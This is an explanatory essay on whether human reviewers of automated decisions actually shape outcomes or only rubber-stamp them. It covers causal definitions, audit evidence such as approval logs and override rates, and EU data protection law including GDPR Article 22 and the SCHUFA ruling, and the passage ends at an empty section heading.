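# Checking that a human was present in a decision versus checking that a human shaped it

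## What is the difference between being present in a decision and shaping it?

Human review is a common safeguard for decisions that computers help to make. Laws, agency rules and company policies let a program prepare a decision about a loan, a medical scan or a welfare claim, provided a person checks the decision before it takes effect or can step in while the program runs. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report more than forty US government policies that require some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Such rules often require only that a person be present, which is weak evidence that the person's judgment affected the result.

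A hypothetical benefits office uses a program that compares each claim with the eligibility rules and recommends payment or refusal. Payments go out automatically, but a refusal letter is sent only after a caseworker clicks "approve". The caseworker always clicks. Some weeks there are hundreds of refusals, and the caseworker has long since stopped opening the claimants' files, which are one screen further on.

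The *decision process* includes every step from the claim to the letter, whether the program or the caseworker carries it out. The caseworker is the *reviewer*, the person who must or may check a recommendation before it takes effect. An inspector who goes through last month's refusals and confirms that each one carries a caseworker's approval has done a *presence check*, which confirms that a person occupied a step in the process. A click, a signature or a named role can satisfy it. *Participation* also requires the outcome to depend on the person's own judgment, so that a different judgment would have led to a different result. This caseworker does not participate and is instead *rubber-stamping*, or approving a recommendation without judging it.

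A person can participate in a decision without disagreeing with it. Suppose a colleague at the next desk reads every file and would hold back any refusal that looked wrong. If the program makes no mistakes that week, the colleague approves everything too, but has still participated because they would have stopped a bad refusal.

### Gates and switches

People usually describe the caseworker as a "human in the loop". Someone who watches an automatic process and can interrupt it is "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define these spatial metaphors by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but they can intervene to prevent, change or override one. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person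 on the loop to a switch, which can redirect the process but is not necessary for it to run.

In practice, a small design change can separate the two. Baum and Laux point to neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but the human's causal role has changed in kind. If the benefits office reprogrammed its queue so that refusals went out at five o'clock unless someone stopped them, the caseworker would have the same desk and screen, but doing nothing would now let every letter go out instead of holding it back.

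A person's role also depends heavily on where one draws the boundaries of the process. A driver whose car asks for confirmation before each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but only on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless the driver objects. The caseworker is a gate for refusals and has no role in payments.

The caseworker never reads anything, but that doesn't change the causal classification. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so the caseworker is fully in the loop. The caseworker is a necessary cause of every refusal the office sends without contributing any judgment.

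A refusal goes out only if the program recommends one and the caseworker clicks, so the click is necessary. Participation concerns the caseworker's judgment, meaning what they would conclude about the claim after reading the file. This caseworker clicks whatever that conclusion would be, so a script that pressed the button would send exactly the same letters. The click works like the power button on a radio, an example philosophers of causation use to make a similar point. The music depends on both the power button and the tuning dial, but only the dial makes a difference to which station plays.

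Baum and Laux argue that having to click "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer if they click without genuine judgment. They reserve the term for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They also consider the opposite case, a person on the loop who pays attention and deliberately leaves a sound decision alone. That person makes no causal difference to the decision but would have objected if it had been defective, and much of good oversight consists in this readiness to object.

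*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to set a stricter test. It models the automatic part of the process as an oracle machine, an idealised computer that can pause and ask an outside source a question. Here that source is a person. The question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch on the answer and end in more than one output. Stopping the machine does not count as an output. If the person can only stop the machine, the paper calls this "trivial monitoring", as when a driver gets a single route from a navigation program and can take it or ignore it. A driver who chooses among several routes performs an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", the driver goes back and forth with the program about when to leave, who is coming and whether to travel at all.

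By this test, a lone "approve" button provides only trivial monitoring, even when the person using it reads every file. That seems too strict for a benefits office, because blocking a refusal changes the result for the claimant, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves accept that the power to stop a machine may be crucial for safety. In another respect the test is too lenient, because it covers only what the design permits and not what the person does with it. A caseworker who always picks the first of four outcomes on a menu answers a real query every time without judging any of the cases.

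The phrase "own judgment" raises a further difficulty. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a machine from people who form it through one. A judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case could in principle have reached the same judgment without the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because an augmented-reality display draws them could not have reached the same judgment without the display. A caseworker who reads only the program's summary of the claim is somewhere in between. The caseworker's verdict may change the outcome, but the program has already strongly influenced that verdict. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and machines, makes the general point that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives come up can shape a decision without having the right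 to approve it. Participation is therefore a matter of degree, and treating it as yes-or-no is a simplification that works best for extreme cases like the one in the benefits office.

Researchers disagree on what to call that case. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count a rubber-stamping reviewer as a human in the loop, because they study a body of law that regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, require "meaningful influence" over particular cases. On their definition the caseworker only appears to be in the loop, a condition they name "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object without serving its function. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the metaphor. They argue that the loop is real in robotics, where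 information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery, but that a deployed decision system usually has no such return path, and talk of loops mostly helps vendors reassure people. The gate definition has the advantage of separating the question of whether the process needs the person from the question of whether the person thinks.

### Two older versions of the idea

The distinction is much older than the software. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) wrote about poor neighbourhoods in the United States whose residents formally had a say in federal programmes for urban renewal and poverty relief. Arnstein distinguished "the empty ritual of participation" from the real power to affect the outcome, and ranked eight forms of involvement by how much power they gave residents.

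| Rungs | Forms of involvement | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation |
| 3–5 | Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism |
| 6–8 | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power |

On the tokenism rungs of Arnstein's ladder, residents may hear and be heard, and may even advise, but officials keep the right to decide and don't have to act on what they hear. When officials offer only consultation, Arnstein observed, they measure participation by how many people come to meetings, take brochures home or answer a questionnaire, which are all checks of presence. At one meeting in New Haven, officials told a large and mostly hostile crowd that its attendance was an example of participation in planning. They then asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

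Arnstein also reported a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents needed consumer education because the local shops overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the consumer education and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. So consultation, which sits in the middle of the ladder, changed the plan. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said the real world might have 150 rungs. It ranks the power that an arrangement grants, which is a good guide to influence but not the same thing. The caseworker, for example, has a good deal of power on paper, but the veto over every refusal changes nothing.

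The terms for this difference come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have formal authority over a board but often little control of it, and that top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. In their model, information separates the two kinds of authority.

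The model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Learning costs effort, and the cost climbs steeply as *E* rises. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests coincide. Before subtracting the cost of effort, her expected payoff is

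*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α·B*.

The second term represents rubber-stamping. With probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, the superior signs off on the subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the caseworker can stand for the superior and the program for the subordinate. If the program always has a recommendation ready (*e* = 1) and the caseworker has time to look properly into one file in twenty (*E* = 0.05), the caseworker has formal authority over every refusal, but the program's recommendation settles 95% of them. The part of the model about information carries over, although the fit is not perfect. A program has no career or perks to pursue, though the people who commissioned it may have aims of their own. The model also makes rubber-stamping seem somewhat less blameworthy. An uninformed superior who says yes is behaving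 sensibly, because she knows less than the subordinate and choosing blindly could turn out worse. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and both depend on how an organisation arranges the work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe the same drift in organisations that adopt AI, which can keep nominal human oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is.

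### Three questions

Claims about human oversight often conflate whether a person was present, whether that person affected the outcome, and whether the effect was good. The answers to these three questions differ between versions of the benefits office.

| What happens to refusals | Was a person there? | Did the person affect the outcome? | Was the effect good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker approves all of them unread | Yes | No | There is no effect to judge |
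| The caseworker reads the files and holds back the wrong refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The caseworker holds back correct refusals on a hunch | Yes | Yes | No |
| They go out automatically, below a score that a manager chose | No | Yes, through the score | It depends on the score |

A presence check can show only whether a human was present. European data protection law, for instance, attaches special protections to decisions based solely on automated processing, so merely including a human step can be useful to an office. But as the last row shows, a person can shape outcomes earlier in the process without reviewing any individual cases.

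Treating a reviewer's presence in a decision as evidence that they shaped it harms the reviewer as well as the claimant. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. A caseworker in that position can be held responsible for a wrong refusal because their approval is on it.

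Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is a sensible standard for a safeguard, but crediting the reviewer with a reduction in harm also requires knowing that the reviewer caused it. If an office buys a better program, wrong refusals may fall even though the caseworker approves everything without reading it. Even a reviewer who does shape decisions may not reduce harm, because human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases.

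An office has to decide what its review is for before it can judge whether the review works. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role that a person in an automated process may fill, and correcting mistakes is only one. A regulator may want someone there to give reasons, to respect the dignity of the person affected, to be accountable, or to slow things down, and may accept some loss of accuracy in return. Some of these aims need a reviewer who participates, but others may not. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the person's justifications are accurate, and a caseworker who clicks without reading does well enough for that purpose.

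## Why can a record of human approval not show that the human made a difference?

An office that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes will usually look for evidence that they do in the approval log, which lists the program's recommendation and the reviewer's decision in each case. An auditor can learn little from this log, as the following examples of four imaginary reviewers show.

Suppose four reviewers each handle 1,000 applications. A program recommends yes or no on each one, and the reviewer can accept or reverse the recommendation. For Reviewers A, B and C, the program is wrong on 50 applications. Reviewer A reverses 30 of the wrong recommendations and nothing else, which leaves 20 errors. Reviewer B also reverses 30 recommendations but picks them at random. Because only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, B's reversals fix 1.5 errors and create 28.5 on average, which leaves about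 77 errors, more than if there had been no reviewer. Reviewer C approves everything unread, which leaves all 50 errors. Reviewer D reads every application carefully but also approves everything, because D's program happens to make no errors.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left | Approval rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 97% |
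| B | 50 | about 1.5 | about 28.5 | about 77 | 97% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| D | 0 | none to fix | 0 | 0 | 100% |

An auditor can see which 30 applications A and B each changed, but the log doesn't record the right answers, so the auditor can't tell from it that A's changes were corrections and B's were noise. C and D leave identical logs of a thousand approvals, with no changes to compare.

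A cleverer analysis of the log would not help. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on the oversight of AI agents, Janssen (2026) defines a question as answerable from a record when some procedure can recover the true answer from the record alone. Any such procedure gives the same result for identical records. If D would have stopped a wrong recommendation and C would not, the true answers differ while the logs match, so no such procedure exists. Making the log tamper-proof doesn't change this, since it only establishes that nobody altered the entries afterwards.

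Janssen applies the definition to findings about specific events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. A bare action log cannot show that either, because it lists what ran and when, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. A better log could record both. Participation is harder to log because it depends on what the reviewer would have done with a wrong recommendation, and D never received one.

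### Agreement rates and causal influence

Let *R* be the program's recommendation and *D* the final decision (the symbol has nothing to do with Reviewer D). An approval log gives

P(*D* = *R*),

the share of cases in which the decision matched the recommendation. Participation concerns

P(*D* ≠ *R* | do(*R* = wrong)),

the probability that the decision would depart from the recommendation if someone made the recommendation wrong.

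The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The ordinary conditional probability, P(*D* ≠ *R* | *R* = wrong), describes cases in which the recommendation turned out to be wrong. In contrast, do(*R* = wrong) means that someone sets the recommendation to the wrong answer and leaves the application, the reviewer and the workload unchanged. The standard illustration of the difference is a barometer. A falling needle is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make it rain.

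The two probabilities can differ for a reviewer as well. Suppose the program makes most of its mistakes on applications with illegible bank statements, which the reviewer can't read either. The reviewer will miss most of the program's own mistakes, but might catch nearly every mistake that someone planted in a legible file. The reviewer can also be better at catching the program's own mistakes than planted ones. If the program attaches a low-confidence warning to most of its own mistakes, the reviewer may catch those and still miss a planted mistake that has no warning. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say what kind of wrong recommendation they mean.

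Even if a reviewer treats natural and planted errors alike, the approval rate does not determine how many errors they catch. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *h* the share of those that the reviewer reverses, known as the *catch rate*. Let *f* be the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer reverses by mistake. The *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer changes, is then

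1 − P(*D* = *R*) = *e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The log records only the total override rate. Reviewer A has *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0, and Reviewer B has 0.03 for both, but each has an override rate of 3%. Even an auditor who knew that 5% of the recommendations were wrong could conclude only that the catch rate was between 0 and 60%, and that between 20 and 80 errors remained. For Reviewer D, *e* is zero, so *h* drops out of the equation and any catch rate fits the log.

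The override rate is decisive only when it is zero and the auditor knows that the program made mistakes, because that means the reviewer caught none of them. An auditor could expose Reviewer C this way, but only after someone had checked the applications independently.

A high catch rate does not establish judgment either. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation catches every error, and one who tosses a coin catches half. The auditor has to compare *h* with *f*, as in signal detection theory, a statistical framework for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score checking tasks in tests of how well people work with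 an AI assistant. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, from the *threshold*, how much evidence the person wants before stepping in. Reviewer B has no sensitivity, because B is as likely to reverse a right recommendation as a wrong one.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates, the usual measures in studies of AI assistance, don't reveal shifts in this threshold. A reviewer who can't recognise errors and one who recognises them but wants overwhelming proof will both rarely override the AI. An office could help the second reviewer by making it easier to object, but this wouldn't help the first. The cause may also lie outside the reviewer. One precondition for successful monitoring that Gaube and colleagues list is that the relevant cues be accessible, observable and timely. For example,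 a reviewer can't be expected to notice that a payslip is forged if the screen doesn't show the payslip.

The accuracy of the final decisions looks like better evidence than the approval rate, but a good program swamps the reviewer's contribution. Peh and colleagues work out by how much. Someone who can't do the human part of a task can still copy the AI's answer, and the success rate of the best such cheap strategy is what they call the "AI floor". If the floor is *c* and a person with the skill to do the human part succeeds with probability *F*, the overall chance of a correct result is

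*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)·*F*.

Peh and colleagues show that the floor multiplies the information a task gives about the person by 1 − *c*/*P*. In the example, approving everything unread is right 95% of the time, so *c* = 0.95. Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors, so *P* = 0.98 and the multiplier is about 0.03. We would need about 33 ordinary applications to learn as much about A's skill as we would from one on which copying the program always failed. If the program were more accurate, we would need even more applications.

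These calculations also assume that somebody knows the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that this holds for many oversight tasks. They imagine a program that chooses candidates for job interviews. Its provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard of fairness, and they ask whether the employer's reviewer would be bound by that standard. Without a settled answer, it's hard to show that a reviewer fell for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove it.

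*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to express a person's causal responsibility for an outcome as a single number, and applies the measure to autonomous weapons. But the model assumes full knowledge of the characteristics of both the human and the machine, and that these stay the same over time. An approval log doesn't give an auditor that knowledge.

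### The same problem in the theory of computation

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction. Each corresponds to a different kind of mathematical object. A lender can illustrate all three.

In trivial monitoring, the program computes a *total function*, which gives an output for every input without any help. For example, a clerk who can only release or halt a program's loan decisions never changes what the program computes.

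An endpoint action is a *many-one reduction*. The program turns the case into a single question, and the person's answer becomes the output. For example, a program calculates a credit score and passes it to a loan officer, who decides.

An involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, in which the program can query the human any number of times and later queries can depend on earlier answers. A credit program might prompt the human to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, and then what information should replace a missing credit history.

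All four reviewers in the example have an endpoint action, since each can turn a yes into a no, but having that power doesn't show how they use it. Chiodo and colleagues discuss SCHUFA, a German company that sold credit scores to banks, which then formally decided on the loans. If a bank accepts everyone above a cut-off score and rejects everyone below it, they argue, the bank is only applying a rule, and the whole arrangement collapses into a total function. Reviewer C also only applies a rule, the simplest possible one. Reviewer D's decisions so far fit the same total function, so an auditor can't tell C and D apart from the record. They could still differ on the next input, and might first do so when the program makes its first mistake.

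Chiodo and colleagues admit that showing a human is in the loop is easy, but verifying how much the process will require of that human is much harder. Verifying this requires analysing the whole computation, because a question can look important and have no effect. In their example, a machine tries to guess a whole number *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even gives the machine no information about *n* unless it also learns whether *k* is even. A designer could also have the program ask a sensible question, store the answer and then ignore it, or even do the opposite. The log would contain the person's considered answer but wouldn't show that the program had disregarded it.

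Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interactions because these give the person more opportunities to contribute. But more interaction makes the person's influence harder to trace. The person's answers change what the program does next, and the program's questions change how the person sees the case, so even a complete log may not show whether the person affected the result. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. That may be too pessimistic when the program can be restarted from the same point, because a tester can then change one answer and see whether the outcome changes.

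### What other traces can rule out

Auditors can check more than approvals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that declaring that human oversight exists doesn't prove that it does, and recommends checking correction rates, reasons for rejection, review times and staff training. These checks are attractive partly because they take few resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the difficulty of balancing simple but potentially ineffective checklists with resource-intensive empirical tests. Each of these records can expose some sham reviews, but all become less informative once an organisation rewards people for producing them.

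| Trace | What it can rule out | What it cannot show | How people can meet it as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or click | Nobody carried out the step | That the person read the file | Approve cases in batches |
| Time on page | The review was too short for reading | That the person was reading | Leave the file open |
| Override rate | The reviewer never disagrees | That the changes were right | Change cases at random, or stop objecting |
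| Written reasons | The reviewer only clicked | That the reasons led to the decision | Paste stock phrases |
| Training certificate | The reviewer had no instruction | That the reviewer applies it | Complete the course and carry on as before |

A secure signature establishes who approved something, but its value as evidence depends on what that person could see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. The paper therefore recommends that evaluations of oversight measure error detection, the quality of interventions, workload and recovery, not merely "the presence of an approval widget".

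The same record of approval can also mean different things within one process. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager looks mainly at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked on each. A successful candidate may have had a proper review, so an employer's report that managers review applications could be true for the people it hires but false for most of those it rejects.

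A reviewer who approves a ten-page file after two seconds hasn't read it, but twenty minutes on the page proves only that the page was open. The right minimum time also varies with the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving may take less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A fixed minimum would slow down the first kind of review for no benefit and might still be too short for the second.

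Managers can push an override rate up or down. The EDPS reports that when Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A low override rate at such an office is weak evidence of what the advisers thought of the categories. A minimum quota for overrides would be no better, because changing 30 cases at random, as Reviewer B does, is much less work than finding 30 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that auditors combine the figures with reviews of individual cases.

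**Written reasons.** In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each override of an AI decision and the reasons for it. Reviewers C and D would both have empty override logs. The toolkit also asks for a record of review decisions and the considerations behind them, which at least covers agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Requiring reasons for both removes an incentive to agree, since a reviewer who has to write a paragraph only when objecting can save time by agreeing.

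A reviewer's reason that cites something found only in the original file is decent evidence that somebody opened it. But reviewers can copy most reasons from the program's summary or have a language model write them. Even a sincere reason may leave out how much the machine influenced the decision.

A training certificate does not show that a reviewer made a difference. The hiring manager in the ICO's example was trained to review all the scores but still only glanced at the red candidates. In its older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, the ICO cautions against treating training and monitoring as the main remedy for automation bias. It wants organisations to build in controls from the design stage, and suggests that reviewers who see only the data the program used may not be contributing anything of their own.

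Combining traces, such as review times and stated reasons, is more useful for showing that a reviewer made no difference than for showing that they made one. A thousand two-second approvals with identical reasons are strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If the approvals took ten minutes each and gave varied reasons, rubber-stamping is less likely, but an auditor would find the same record if the reviewer had read diligently and missed every error.

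### Careful agreement

It may seem unfair to doubt Reviewer D just because D never changed anything. If D would have stopped a wrong recommendation, D has participated as fully as the colleague in the benefits office who reads every file. Baum and Laux describe watching attentively without intervening as certifying the output.

But an auditor can't give D credit for this from the log. D might read every word and still fail to recognise an error. D may not know whether they would recognise an error, having never seen one.

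Rules that treat frequent agreement as suspicious run into the same difficulty. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), a law firm's summary, the ICO wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they assessed its output. Such a flag is a sensible reason to look more closely, but treating it as a verdict would condemn D along with C unless D had some other proof of having assessed the output. The number of conscientious reviewers wrongly condemned would also rise as the program improved.

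Researchers who study how people use AI advice have had to deal with this too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people with an accurate system can perform well simply by complying with it, which isn't appropriate reliance because they aren't distinguishing good advice from bad. One solution is to have people decide before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then sorts the cases in which the first decision and the advice conflict:

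| First decision | AI advice | The person keeps the first decision | The person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), one cannot infer reliance when a person's initial decision matches the advice. The paper therefore measures acceptance only in cases where the two differed, separately for correct and incorrect advice. For data without initial decisions, it uses a control group that worked without AI. The share of that group who disagreed with the AI on a case indicates how many people the advice could have moved, and the difference between the average decisions of people with and without AI indicates how many it did move. This method works for groups but doesn't identify which individuals the advice moved.

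An office could adopt the first method and hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision. If D writes "yes" and the program then recommends "yes", that is good evidence that D formed some judgment, which C could imitate only by guessing. This method takes more time, because D has to decide every case from scratch. It also doesn't show whether D would keep a decision after seeing a different recommendation, since someone who judges well alone may still defer to a confidently worded one.

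We can find that out only if D faces a wrong recommendation. Most programs will eventually produce some in ordinary use, and if the office later establishes the right answers, it can check how the reviewer handled the errors. With a program as good as D's, someone would have to insert a *seeded error*, a wrong recommendation planted to see whether the reviewer notices.

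## What do data protection and AI laws ask for, and what evidence would satisfy them?

Several laws require an organisation to show that a human was properly involved in a decision, but its ordinary records can't prove that a reviewer participated. It could offer evidence that the reviewer was present, such as a name next to every decision, or evidence of the reviewer's working conditions, such as training, time, information and the authority to say no. It could also offer evidence that the reviewer affected decisions, such as errors they found and corrected. The laws mostly require evidence about working conditions. Where they mention the reviewer's effect on decisions, they don't make clear how to prove it.

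### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has legal effects. European data protection authorities treat this right as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

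A decision can therefore fall outside the ban if a human takes part before it is made. Human intervention on request afterwards is only a safeguard, because the decision was still automated. The benefits office would argue that the ban doesn't cover its refusals because a caseworker approves each one.

Under guidelines the European authorities issued in 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated even if it includes a person's click, which is not itself automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the guidelines' central rule that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". For example, if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated.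 To count as involved, a person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and the organisation must ensure that this oversight is more than "a token gesture". The caseworker has the authority and perhaps the competence, but considers no data, so under the guidelines the office's refusals are solely automated.

The guidelines tell organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in their data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires this study of risks before high-risk processing. The assessment describes a planned role, so it is at most evidence that a human was present. A job description can show authority and a qualification can show competence, but both are evidence about working conditions. Only the phrase "actual influence on the result" concerns the human's effect on the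 decision, and the guidelines don't explain how much influence is enough or how to demonstrate it.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it would require the reviewer to have changed some results, so Reviewer D, who read a thousand applications and rightly approved them all, would fail. It could also mean that the result depended on the reviewer's judgment, which is participation. The second interpretation fits the guidelines better. In another of their examples, a decision is not solely automated because a human reviews a recommendation, considers other factors and makes the final decision, and the human doesn't have to depart from the recommendation. But an office would find this kind of influence much harder to prove than changed results, which it could list.

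The burden of proof is on the office, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. The Dutch tax service used automated tools to select people for checks. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax service could not yet demonstrate that it did. In a letter of August 2025, it asked for a plan under which a selection would have significant consequences for someone only after such intervention. Even if staff were reviewing every case carefully, the regulator's concern would have remained until the tax service could demonstrate that they were. An Amsterdam appeal court had reasoned similarly in a 2023 ruling against Uber.

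### When the score is the decision

Some organisations produce a score and leave the decision to somebody else. The German credit agency SCHUFA supplied scores to banks, which formally decided on loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that these customers made the decisions. A person whom the court calls OQ had been refused a loan and had asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

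The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation of the automated decision from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be treated as having made a decision, and the bank would generally lack the information to give that explanation.

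So having a loan officer make the final decision does not take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22. The Dutch government read the ruling the same way in a letter published by the Dutch parliament. If the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, the decision is automated even though a human takes the final step.

Evidence that a human was present has almost no value under this ruling. SCHUFA could collect any number of loan officers' signatures without changing the legal result. More useful evidence would show what the banks do with low scores, for example how many low-scoring applicants they accept and what other information leads them to do so. SCHUFA may not have this evidence, since the banks make those choices.

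The ruling also gives agreement rates some legal weight. A finding that low scores almost always lead to refusal was enough for the CJEU to treat the score as decisive. A bank with a good scoring system and diligent loan officers would have to explain why the officers' near-perfect agreement with the scores doesn't mean they rely on them. The ruling doesn't give a number for "strongly", so it is unclear how Article 22 applies to a score that determines, say, 70% of decisions.

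### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to make the word "meaningful" easier to apply by asking organisations practical questions about their staff, technology, work process and management. It consulted on these questions in March 2025 and completed the guidelines that July, according to *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) on the Dutch government's Digital Government website. The consultation document calls the reviewer an "assessor".

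Most of the questions concern working conditions, including whether assessors have information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can correct its data, how many cases they handle a day, and whether they are penalized for disagreeing. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor who can check more than the clock-in time sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager gets an alert about a poorly performing employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. Nobody has told the manager how to change an entry, so the manager exercises judgment but has no influence. Walking through one case with the manager would reveal this problem, but a written policy that lets managers overrule the system would not.

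The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also considers whose interests the assessor serves. An intermediary that handles insurance claims might tell both its software designers and its assessors not to favour policyholders too often. These assessors could strongly influence individual claims, and their influence would leave policyholders worse off.

A few of the suggestions would produce evidence of whether assessors influence decisions. An organisation can have assessors decide some cases before the algorithm does, and compare the answers. It can count how often they reject the algorithm's output, which the regulator describes as a starting point for further investigation. It can add randomly chosen people to a list of people the algorithm flagged, so assessors can't assume everyone on it is a risk. It can also carry out "mystery shopping", deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs to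 check whether assessors object. The regulator warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly.

An organisation doesn't have to do any of this, and it could answer every question in writing without having a single effective assessor. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that the document is not a checklist and that not every question applies to every process. Some courts have been firmer about particular conditions. The document cites an Austrian administrative court that required an organisation to train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically. A training record could largely satisfy that ruling, but it would show only that the staff had received the instruction.

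### The United Kingdom and California

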